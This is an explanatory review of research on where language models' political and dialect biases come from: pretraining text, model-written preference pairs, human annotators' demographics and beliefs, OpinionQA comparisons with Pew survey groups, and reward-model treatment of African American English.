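The DPO mix contains no human preferences. For many of its roughly 260,000 pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected answer from a Qwen3 model about fifty times smaller, assuming the larger model's answer would be better. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers written by models.

People still influenced the data indirectly. Users chose the subjects of many prompts, and human judgements may have helped train the models that wrote the answers. The developers also made one openly political choice when they removed examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". But the OLMo 3 ratios are not evidence of the opinions of a particular group of annotators, because no such group labelled the data.

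The ratio for the DPO mix is also weak evidence of which way that stage pushes the model. If the large and small Qwen models both give a left-leaning answer to a question, the pair adds a left-leaning document to the count but hardly pushes the model left, because DPO trains the model only on the difference between the two answers. Measuring the push would require comparing the preferred and rejected answers in each pair.

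The developers started the assistant's SFT stage from a version of the model they had already trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples, rather than from the base model. Most of the answers in those examples came from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Ceron and colleagues did not analyse the reasoning data, so any change between the base model and the SFT version could come from either that data or the assistant's SFT data.

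### Comparing the data's positions with the model's

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own positions using 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications are online quizzes that match voters with parties. Agreeing that all parents should get free childcare for at least three days a week, for example, counts as support for a larger welfare state. Each statement had six versions, including a negation and a reversal, to detect models that agree with everything. Every model answered each version 30 times under each of 12 forms of instruction, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

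The model's stance on a policy p is an average over the statements j that bear on it:

model stance(p) = average of a(p, j) × r(j)

Here a(p, j) is +1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it, and r(j) is the model's response, from −1 for consistent disagreement to +1 for consistent agreement. A stance near zero means the model's answers don't consistently support or oppose the policy.

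For the training text, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. With S supporting documents and O opposing ones,

data stance(p) = (S − O) / (S + O)

The counts for "liberal society" give 0.94 in the SFT data and 0.58 in Dolma. These judgements are harder than choosing between left and right. Two people who labelled 200 documents agreed well on environmental protection but only moderately on restrictive financial policy (a score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

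All the collections leaned the same way on each of the eight issues. They favoured welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. They opposed free-market economics, spending cuts and limits on migration, and weakly opposed tougher law and order. OLMo 3 leaned the same way at every stage, starting with the base model. The SFT data had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on five issues, and the DPO data did on three.

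The correlation between data and model stances averaged 0.88 over seven pairings. In OLMo 3, it was 0.92 for the base model and Dolma 3, 0.91 for the base model and Dolmino 3, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, though the Pythia result was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues interpret the high correlation in the OLMo 3 base model as a sign that pretraining establishes the link between the stances in the data and those of the model, but they note that correlation does not prove causation.

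The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. The 95% interval for the OLMo 3 base model and Dolmino 3 runs from 0.59 to 0.98, so the rise to 0.96 after SFT could be chance. The eight points also fall into two groups: four policies that the left tends to favour and four that it tends to oppose. Based on the document counts, a hypothetical model that took the left-leaning side of every issue with equal force would correlate at 0.93 with Dolma. A high correlation therefore mostly shows that the data and the model both lean left, which many causes could explain.

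The match is not specific to a model's own training text either. The four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2 should therefore match the Pile, which was not part of its training, almost as well as it matches RefinedWeb. Ceron and colleagues chose collections that do not overlap so that shared documents could not explain the results, but the collections were too similar to show whether a different political balance would produce a different model.

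### Adding partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) created that difference themselves in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six text collections of similar size, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning from news outlets, and the same three from Reddit, and removed posts that a classifier labelled hateful. They then continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection and tested every version on the Political Compass, which has 62 statements and two scales, economic and social, each running from −10 to 10.

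Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller. For RoBERTa, the Reddit collections shifted the social score by an average of 1.60 points and the news collections by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

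Feng and colleagues then trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. All five learned from the same labelled examples, so differences between annotators cannot explain the results. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for its right-leaning counterpart. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version led 86.9 to 85.1. The pattern had exceptions: the same right-leaning version was the worst of the four partisan versions at recognising hate speech against men.

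When detecting misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. RoBERTa's overall accuracy was 88.8% without training on partisan text, 88.6% after training on left-leaning news and 86.0% after training on right-leaning Reddit posts.

This is the clearest evidence that political text in pretraining can change a model's judgements even after identical fine-tuning. It is uncertain how far this applies to OLMo 3, because RoBERTa is a small model that fills in missing words, and it was trained on concentrated partisan text just before fine-tuning. In Dolma 3, political documents make up about 6% of the sampled text and are mixed in with everything else.

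*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies of government influence on training text, including an experiment that applies the method to a model closer to current ones. The researchers found that models responded more favourably to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is only a correlation, so they looked for a mechanism in China. They found material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated in open training collections, then continued the pretraining of an open model on state-coordinated media to test its effect. They conclude that state control of the media already influences what models write, through the training data. However, they studied attitudes to governments, and their experiment does not measure the effect of a 1.8-to-1 balance between left and right.

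### Why base models can look neutral

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) seems to have found little slant in base models, which should already show it if it begins in pretraining. He gave 11 political tests to 24 assistants, ten times each, and most tests placed most of the assistants left of centre. On the Political Compass, the assistants averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social scale. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre.

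However, those base models scored about the same as randomly chosen answers. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the assistants. A language model converted the remaining responses into test answers, and for the base models it agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time. Rozado called the base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". He noted that the lean could come from the pretraining text and become visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning were politically neutral.

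For example, suppose a base model has a lean of −4 but answers at random 80% of the time. Random answers average out near the centre, so the model would score about −0.8 on the test. If fine-tuning then taught it to answer every question coherently, its score would fall to −4 even though its lean hadn't changed.

Averaging over issues can also hide a lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters, and found that the models' moderate overall positions were the net result of strongly partisan positions on different topics.

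Ceron and colleagues were better placed to detect a faint lean, because they collected thousands of answers per statement and examined each policy separately. They still found only weak signals in the base models. OLMo 3's base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. Pythia also leaned slightly towards restricting migration, against the balance of its training text. Pythia's results are similar to what Rozado found in other early base models, so the researchers differ more in how they interpret a weak signal than in what they found.

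Base models also show a faint left lean under other methods. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) again found them near the centre on political tests, even after showing them examples of how to answer. When he had them write freely, their wording was slightly closer to that of Democratic members of Congress than to that of Republicans. Their policy proposals were mostly left-leaning, and they wrote somewhat more warmly about left-leaning public figures. The assistants also leaned left on all three measures, generally more strongly than the base models.

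It is still unclear whether fine-tuning adds to the lean or only makes it easier to measure. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports a significant shift to the left after fine-tuning, but the base models answered so poorly that its estimates for them, all near zero, are very uncertain. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reduces that problem by putting examples in the prompt, without which the Llama and OLMo base models gave no yes-or-no answers. Fine-tuning then had a small or moderate effect on most of the seven questions tested, and on a few, such as one about stay-at-home parenting, it reversed the lean. Clearer answers alone are unlikely to explain a reversal, so fine-tuning probably changes some positions.

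Most likely, pretraining text gives these models a mild lean to the left, and fine-tuning makes that lean more consistent and, on some issues, stronger. Developers can also override it. In a 2024 study, Rozado took GPT-3.5, which had already been trained as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on about 32,000 passages from conservative magazines, books and model-written answers. It then scored on the right in political orientation tests, while another copy moved further left after fine-tuning on a similar number of left-leaning passages.

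## The annotators of the first assistants and the opinions their models expressed

Other models wrote most of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, so it reveals little about what human annotators contribute. The assistants of 2022 are more informative because people wrote their example answers and ranked their outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic also published a few facts about those people, and other researchers soon compared the opinions OpenAI's models expressed with those of the American public.

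### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI recruited its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues explain that for legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they gave candidates a four-part test. First, candidates flagged text that might arouse strong negative feelings, including political text, and the researchers checked how often the flags matched their own. Second, candidates ranked model answers, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Third, candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third, but used their judgement to make the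 final choice.

Candidates scored higher on half of this test if they agreed with OpenAI's researchers, so the researchers partly selected the pool's values. The contractors were still not unusually like-minded. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group from the same two suppliers, hired without the test, agreed on 77.3%.

Nineteen contractors answered an optional, anonymous survey. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian, six as White, three as Latinx, two as Black and one as East Asian; some chose more than one category. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest nationalities at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. The published answer options include no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian". Men slightly outnumbered women, about three quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Seventeen of the nineteen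 had a university degree.

About half the contractors did not respond, so the share of graduates in the whole pool could be anywhere from about 43%, if none of the other 21 or so had a degree, to 95%, if all of them did. The published results do not cover politics or religion, so they cannot show whether the contractors leaned left or right.

The pool also changed from one project to the next. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the 21 labellers who answered a similar survey were more likely to be White and American. The crowdworkers for Google's chatbot *LaMDA* (2022) also skewed young, with people aged 25 to 34 over-represented. Google's report attributes this to how the company recruited them.

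### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic found most of its annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and invited only workers based in the United States. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), data from the general and international workforce had looked considerably worse in spot-checks. Each worker talked with the model, saw two replies at every turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

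About 20 people produced some 80% of Anthropic's early data. The company's researchers reviewed their conversations and kept working with those who wrote in a sophisticated and varied way, regardless of which replies they had preferred. Unlike OpenAI, which had selected workers for agreement, Anthropic selected them for writing ability, which probably favoured the well-educated. On a sample of 320 comparisons, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

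A related Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), surveyed 324 US workers who tried to make models misbehave. 79% were White, close to the census figure of 75.8%, but 66% had at least a college degree, twice the national share of 32.9%. The survey used the categories of the US census, which covers neither politics nor religion. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so even complete demographics for all 324 would poorly describe who produced the data.

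The two companies' annotators had similar education, as far as anyone can tell, but very different nationalities. Anyone who attributes a model's views on American politics to the people who trained it has to take their nationalities into account.

### How OpinionQA compares a model with the public

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to family life. The questions come from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and thousands of people answered each survey. Pew also records their age, education, income, religion and politics, so each question has a distribution of answers for the public as a whole and for each of 60 groups.

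The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, with the possible answers lettered A, B, C and so on. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter as the next piece of text, rather than having it write a reply. They then left out the option of declining to answer and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 is treated as a population in which 60% choose A.

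The alignment score measures how close two such distributions are:

alignment = average over questions of ( 1 − W / (N − 1) )

N is the number of answers, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving everyone from "a great deal" to the next answer, "a fair amount", adds 1 to W, and moving them one answer further adds another 1. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that the two populations chose answers at opposite ends of the scale on every question. Because the measure accounts for the order of the answers, a small difference of opinion lowers the score less than a complete contradiction.

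### The reversal by education

The opinions of the base model davinci, the original GPT-3, were closer to those of people who had not finished high school than to those of postgraduates. The reverse was true of text-davinci-003, the newest OpenAI assistant in the test. Income and religion followed the same pattern. text-davinci-003 also leaned towards liberals, which the base model barely did.

| Group of Pew respondents | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
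|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.694 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.706 | 0.765 | 0.713 |
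| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.752 | 0.698 |

These gaps are small. On a question with four answers, the difference of 0.032 between the two educational groups for text-davinci-003 is about a tenth of a step between neighbouring answers. The overall drop is larger. Text-davinci-003 matched even postgraduates less closely than davinci had, so it became "more educated" only in that it moved away from postgraduates less than from everybody else. All nine models represented the public as a whole worse than any of the 60 groups did. Most of them were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

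Much of the drop comes from the model's certainty. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas members of real groups nearly always disagree. The alignment score penalises this certainty heavily, and the certainty can also reverse the order of two groups' scores without any change of opinion. For example, on a question with four answers, group A might split 30/25/25/20 and group B 60/25/10/5, so that both groups favour the first answer.

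| Invented model | Score with group A | Score with group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each answer 25% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Always gives the first answer | 0.55 | 0.80 |

An undecided model looks closer to a divided group than to a united one, and the reverse is true of a confident model. If postgraduates agree among themselves more than people without a diploma do, this could explain part of the reversal by education. The scores of the smallest base model, ada, suggest such an effect. Ada has 350 million parameters, against 175 billion for davinci, yet it scored higher than davinci with all six educational groups, from 0.835 for the least educated to 0.800 for postgraduates. Its advantage more likely came from spreading its probability widely, which the score rewards, than from matching American opinion better.

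For ideology, Santurkar and colleagues largely avoided the problem by sharpening each ideological group's distribution until nearly all of it fell on the group's most common answer. They then compared the models with these sharpened distributions on contentious topics. Text-davinci-003 was close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of about 99%, which exaggerates liberal opinion. The evidence for the shift towards liberals is therefore stronger than the evidence for the shift towards the educated.

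The liberal lean varied by topic, and on religion text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives. For each model, the researchers also calculated the share of topics on which the group closest to the model was also the closest overall. This share averaged 0.575 for text-davinci-003, hardly more than davinci's 0.562. When told to answer 500 divisive questions as a member of a particular group, most models moved towards that group, but by roughly the same amount for every group, so they still imitated some groups better than others.

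### Did the annotators cause it?

Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's assistants resemble the respondents to the InstructGPT survey, who were mostly young and had degrees. They add in a footnote that nobody can infer from this match who the annotators were, since OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the workers behind its commercial models. The summarisation project shows how much the company's annotator pool could change within two years.

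The match is also weaker than it first appears. Education fits, but age does not. A young pool should have drawn the model towards young people, yet the gap between the youngest and oldest respondents shrank from 0.025 in davinci to 0.002 in text-davinci-003. Religion doesn't fit easily either. The largest national groups in the contractor survey came from a mostly Catholic country and a mostly Muslim one, yet the model moved towards atheists relative to both faiths. Davinci had been closer to Muslims (0.774) than to atheists (0.759), and text-davinci-003 was closer to atheists (0.713 against 0.696). The contractors' own beliefs are unknown, and a Bangladeshi Muslim may have little in common with an American one on the questions Pew asks. But this is also a reason to doubt that one can infer a model's place in American politics from its annotators' nationalities and degrees.

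Comparing successive versions of the model helps more, because the reversal happened in stages. Santurkar and colleagues describe text-davinci-001 as a model produced by supervised fine-tuning on human-written example answers. Its scores barely varied with education, so it had lost the base model's closeness to the less educated but had not yet moved closer to the more educated. In text-davinci-002, postgraduates moved ahead by 0.016. That model was also trained on example answers, but it started from a different base model, code-davinci-002. The gap then doubled in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning.

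If those descriptions are complete, the first half of the reversal must have come from new pretraining text or new example answers, because it happened before any ranking of answers. Rankings may explain the second half, although OpenAI could have changed other things in the same update. The comparison between davinci and text-davinci-003, which is usually used to illustrate the effect of human feedback, therefore mixes at least three changes.

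The opinions a model expressed may have come from the example answers it was trained on rather than from the rankings, but annotators could have influenced those answers too. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the answers in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set and 11,295 of its roughly 12,700 prompts. Any influence they had there came more from their choice of topics and wording than from their judgments of a model's opinions.

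The effect of the guidelines is harder to separate from that of the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions because they had told contractors to reward honest admissions of uncertainty. The instructions also covered biased and toxic language, so a contractor of any political persuasion who followed them would mark down answers that demean a group. The resulting model could look more liberal on questions about race or gender. Much of the apparent left lean in the OLMo 3 data concerned equality and respect, which suggests that this effect could be large.

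Only 7.7% of the prompts in the reward model's training set requested opinionated content, and 1.1% requested a moral judgement. Contractors could therefore have passed on their politics directly through only a small part of the data. A broad shift in the model's answers to Pew's questions would have to come from generalisation, with the model applying a tone or attitude learned on other subjects to politics.

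AI21's models offer a partial comparison with another company's data. Its tuned model, like OpenAI's, moved towards liberals. The untuned version had scored 0.800 with conservatives and 0.786 with liberals, and the tuned one scored 0.780 and 0.788. But it remained closest to the least educated, with 0.812 against 0.789 for postgraduates. The two shifts that occurred together at OpenAI are therefore separable, and an explanation for one need not be an explanation for the other. (Santurkar and colleagues were not certain that the untuned version had received no instruction training, because AI21 had published few details.)

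So the OpinionQA results are consistent with annotator influence but do not establish it. Researchers have since tested reward models with the same kind of question, which is a step closer to testing the annotators' judgements.

### Forced choices and open answers

A more basic objection is that a choice among lettered answers may not reveal anything about how an assistant behaves in conversation, a question Santurkar and colleagues left open. A chatbot can discuss both sides of the abortion debate or decline to take one, but in OpinionQA it can only pick an answer or choose "Refused". Text-davinci-003 gave "Refused" only about 2% of its probability, even though developers encourage assistants to avoid taking sides. For base models, the letters are an unnatural way to continue the text. Some models gave the permitted answers only about 30% of their total probability on average, and the scores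 were calculated from only that portion.

Röttger and colleagues pressed the objection in 2024 in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, using the Political Compass test. Many earlier studies had used prompts that forced models to pick one of the permitted answers. When they were not forced to choose, the models gave substantively different answers. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice and on small changes of wording, and they changed again when the models could respond in open text. On this view, a forced-choice test measures a model's reaction to the test more than any stable position.

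Some of this applies less to OpinionQA than to the Political Compass. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the answers in a different order, and the results held. Reading probabilities also avoids having to force a reply from the model, and it yields a distribution that researchers can compare with real survey answers. Open text yields such a distribution only after a person or another model classifies the opinion in each passage, which introduces its own errors and biases.

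The best reply comes from studies that dropped the multiple-choice format. When Rozado had models write freely and propose policies, the assistants still leaned left, generally more than the base models did. The direction of the political shift therefore doesn't depend on multiple choice, though its size may well. Free writing about policy also provides no evidence for the finer results on education or income. A score of 0.716 with postgraduates measures how a model completes survey questions. It is not a reliable forecast of what the model would tell a user who asked for advice about schools or taxes, and it is even less reliable for current chatbots, whose developers have rewritten the rules on political topics.

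### What researchers and developers disclose

A survey of 19 contractors is limited evidence, but most researchers provide less. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how papers on language technology describe their annotators. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the field's main conferences and one journal for terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". They then used a language model to extract 26 facts about each of 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers. On a test set of 41 papers, the model agreed with the final human labels about as well as two human readers agreed with each other.

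Papers usually reported where the annotators came from (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they judged (86.0%). They released guidelines detailed enough for others to repeat the work for 34.1% of tasks and mentioned annotator training for 18.7%. Apart from education, papers seldom reported the annotators' personal characteristics, although reporting has improved.

| Characteristic of annotators | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
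|---|---|---|
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figures for education overstate how often papers report it. The researchers told the model to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, and this was the case for 855 of the 1,064 tasks it marked "yes". If the model followed that rule throughout, only about 8% of all tasks reported education for annotators who were not simply labelled experts. Political orientation was reported in 15 of the 2,667 tasks. No paper in the test set had reported it, so the researchers could not check how well the model recognised it, but even a large error would leave the number tiny.

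Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech, bias and stance did not report more about their annotation overall than other papers, although an annotator's background matters most there. Tasks in which people judged a model's output had poorer documentation than tasks that built a dataset. Reporting did not clearly jump after the conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022, and the earlier improvement levelled off. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that a missing detail does not mean the researchers neglected it. They also think their reporting rates may be too high for the field as a whole, because their search favoured papers that draw attention to human annotation.

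The audit covers published research, not the work that companies commission for their own products. Outsiders know even less about commercial assistants because, as Lambert reports, the leading companies do not release their human preference data. Even public data can fail to show which people shaped a model's answers. For OLMo 3, that requires knowing who trained GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, which its published data does not reveal.

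## Annotators' beliefs and the labelling of toxic language

Preference datasets rarely record who the annotators were, but some datasets of toxic language do. Developers train toxicity classifiers on labelled examples of insults and hate speech, and several research teams have asked the annotators about their race, politics and opinions. Researchers can therefore compare annotators' beliefs directly with their labels.

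### Three kinds of post

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with American crowdworkers. In the first, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed anti-Black prejudice without swearing, five were in African American English and contained neither swearing nor prejudice, and five contained swearing but did not insult any group. The researchers did not define "offensive" or "racist" because they wanted personal opinions.

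Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. The Modern Racism Scale, published in 1986, was used to measure racist beliefs. It includes the statement that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. The free-speech questions were about whether people should be allowed to say things that others may find offensive. Traditionalism meant valuing obedience, self-restraint, respect for elders, and custom. The table gives the correlations between some of these scores and the average rating of each kind of post. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

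| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Offensive language harms minorities | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Free speech includes offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
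| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "proper" English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Racist beliefs therefore account for about a third of the variation in participants' ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than 1% for the posts in African American English. Participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White participants gave them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly on the posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected them to.

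The second study was closer to ordinary annotation work. A pool of 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, and each post went to two Black annotators, two White liberals and two White conservatives. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatives rated posts in African American English, some of which now contained swearing, as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The annotator's own race did not significantly affect ratings of any kind of post.

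The strongest correlations arise partly because the posts and the scale items express similar opinions. One anti-Black post complained of not getting government benefits "just for being white", and one item on the racism scale states that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. Anyone who agrees with the item is unlikely to object to the post. Participants also rated the posts before answering the attitude questions, so the ratings could have influenced their answers. The other two kinds of post overlap much less with the scales, and their correlations in the first study never exceed 0.25.

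### A classifier that agrees with some annotators

A toxicity classifier learns which features of a text predict the label. If annotators often mark harmless posts in African American English as offensive, the classifier learns to treat the dialect itself as evidence of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found this problem in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. In an experiment, the researchers also told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, which made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets had not changed, so at least part of the bias came from how annotators read them. The result also shows that guidelines can reduce such a bias without changing who does the labelling.

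In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues compared their annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier. They ran the classifier on the 571 posts, split the annotators at the average of each attitude scale, and checked which group's ratings correlated better with the scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators with above-average racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those below average. On posts in African American English, the scores correlated better with the racism ratings of women than with those of men, and better with the ratings of believers in "proper" English than with those of sceptics.

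The anti-Black result is weak evidence. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and it was one of 80 comparisons. Twenty of these had p-values below 0.1, where chance would produce about eight. The classifier's scores therefore probably match some annotators' ratings more closely than others', but any single borderline result could be due to chance. A correlation also depends on how much the ratings vary. If people low in racist beliefs rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist, their ratings would correlate poorly with any score. Perspective was also trained on labels from other people, whose beliefs are unknown, so the comparison does not establish whose judgements shaped it.

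### Dialect in reward models

Preference data could carry the same bias into an assistant through the reward model. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 open reward models for this bias. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They used rule-based programs to translate the prompts and answers from what the researchers call White Mainstream English into African American English. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

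All 17 models became less accurate at picking the preferred answer after translation. The average drop was 4 percentage points and the largest was 7. The drop was significant for 12 models. In the iPhone example, one model favoured a refusal in the mainstream English version but the answer "1234" in the translated version.

Every model also scored the same answer higher in mainstream English than in African American English, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. The gap remained even when the prompt was in African American English, so a model trained on these rewards would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English.

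These results depend heavily on the translation programs, which made mistakes. In one answer, "lift each other up" became "lift eat otha up". A reward model that scores this lower may be penalizing garbled text that no speaker would write. Mire and colleagues therefore also tested 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, most of them a tweet in African American English and a rewrite in mainstream English. Only six models significantly preferred mainstream English, while nine preferred African American English and two had no significant preference. This test is also limited, because the texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, unlike anything a reward model normally scores. There is fairly strong evidence that reward models are less reliable on altered text, but mixed evidence that they penalize the dialect itself.

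In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used ten reward models to score the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in either mainstream English or African American English. Eight models showed a significant preference for one dialect, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models gave higher scores when algorithm problems were in mainstream English and when logic and planning problems were in African American English.

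Any bias against African American English in the reward models could come from annotators or from pretraining. Mire and colleagues mention that some annotators may see the dialect as obscene or inferior, but annotators had few chances to express such a view in the preference data. Mire and colleagues applied the dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues used on C4 to the public preference data behind 13 of the reward models. The average score for African American English was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written texts in the dialect. If annotators hardly ever saw an answer in African American English, the reward models must have learned their treatment of it largely from pretraining or from other kinds of informal writing that annotators marked down.

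Pretraining is a plausible source, since web filters remove much of the African American English from the text. Yang found that all nine base models she tested were worse at predicting the dialect than matched mainstream text, giving each piece of the dialect text about 43% less probability on average. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models gave a higher probability to a mainstream continuation even when the preceding text was in the dialect, which resembles the reward models' preference for mainstream replies.

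But fine-tuning also matters. In Yang's test, a reward model built on the base version of Llama 8B favoured mainstream English, while one from the same developer built on the instruction-tuned version favoured African American English. Bias can also enter preference data when a language model does the judging instead of human annotators. According to *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated text in African American English as more toxic than its mainstream equivalent.

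Mire and colleagues could not tell these causes apart because they studied existing reward models and did not train their own on different annotators' choices.

### Labels on political content

Annotators' politics also affects labels on subjects other than race. In *Labeler Characteristics Bias*, the public record of an annotation study, Casas and Williams (2022) say researchers commonly check that their annotators agree well enough and then use the labels without further questions. High agreement does not rule out bias if most of the annotators share a point of view. The study's results, published in *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), cover images from the United States and text from the Netherlands. In both cases, annotators' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels on a range of tasks.

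Casas and Williams consider three remedies. Researchers can adjust each label for the annotator's identity, weight the labels so that the pool matches a target population, or model the differences between subgroups directly. Weighting cannot help if a group is missing from the pool, and it gives a few individuals great influence if the group is very small.

Other work also links annotators' beliefs to how they label text. *Whose truth is it anyway* reports that annotators' ideology and political knowledge affected how they judged political stances, in a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands and a close replication in the United States. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that conservative annotators labelled posts about US elections "speculation" less often than other annotators did, and "hate speech" more often. The association with ideology was 0.27 for speculation and 0.17 for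 hate speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. But only 34 crowdworkers supplied the labels, so a few people's habits could explain much of the pattern.

### Individuals and their groups

A difference between groups may be a poor guide to how any one annotator rates a text. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated the share of variation in ratings that annotators' recorded characteristics explained in ten datasets, which ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. The share was 4.5% for the second study by Sap and colleagues, even though the characteristics included attitudes as well as demographics.

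That figure is compatible with the correlation of −0.57 because the two measure different things. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, which removes much of the noise in single ratings. Hu and Collier predicted single ratings and fitted one effect per characteristic across all posts. If a conservative rates anti-Black posts lower and posts in African American English higher, the two differences partly cancel out in such an analysis. Most of the variation also comes from the posts, since some are more offensive than others. Annotators' characteristics explain about 10% of the disagreement about the same post.

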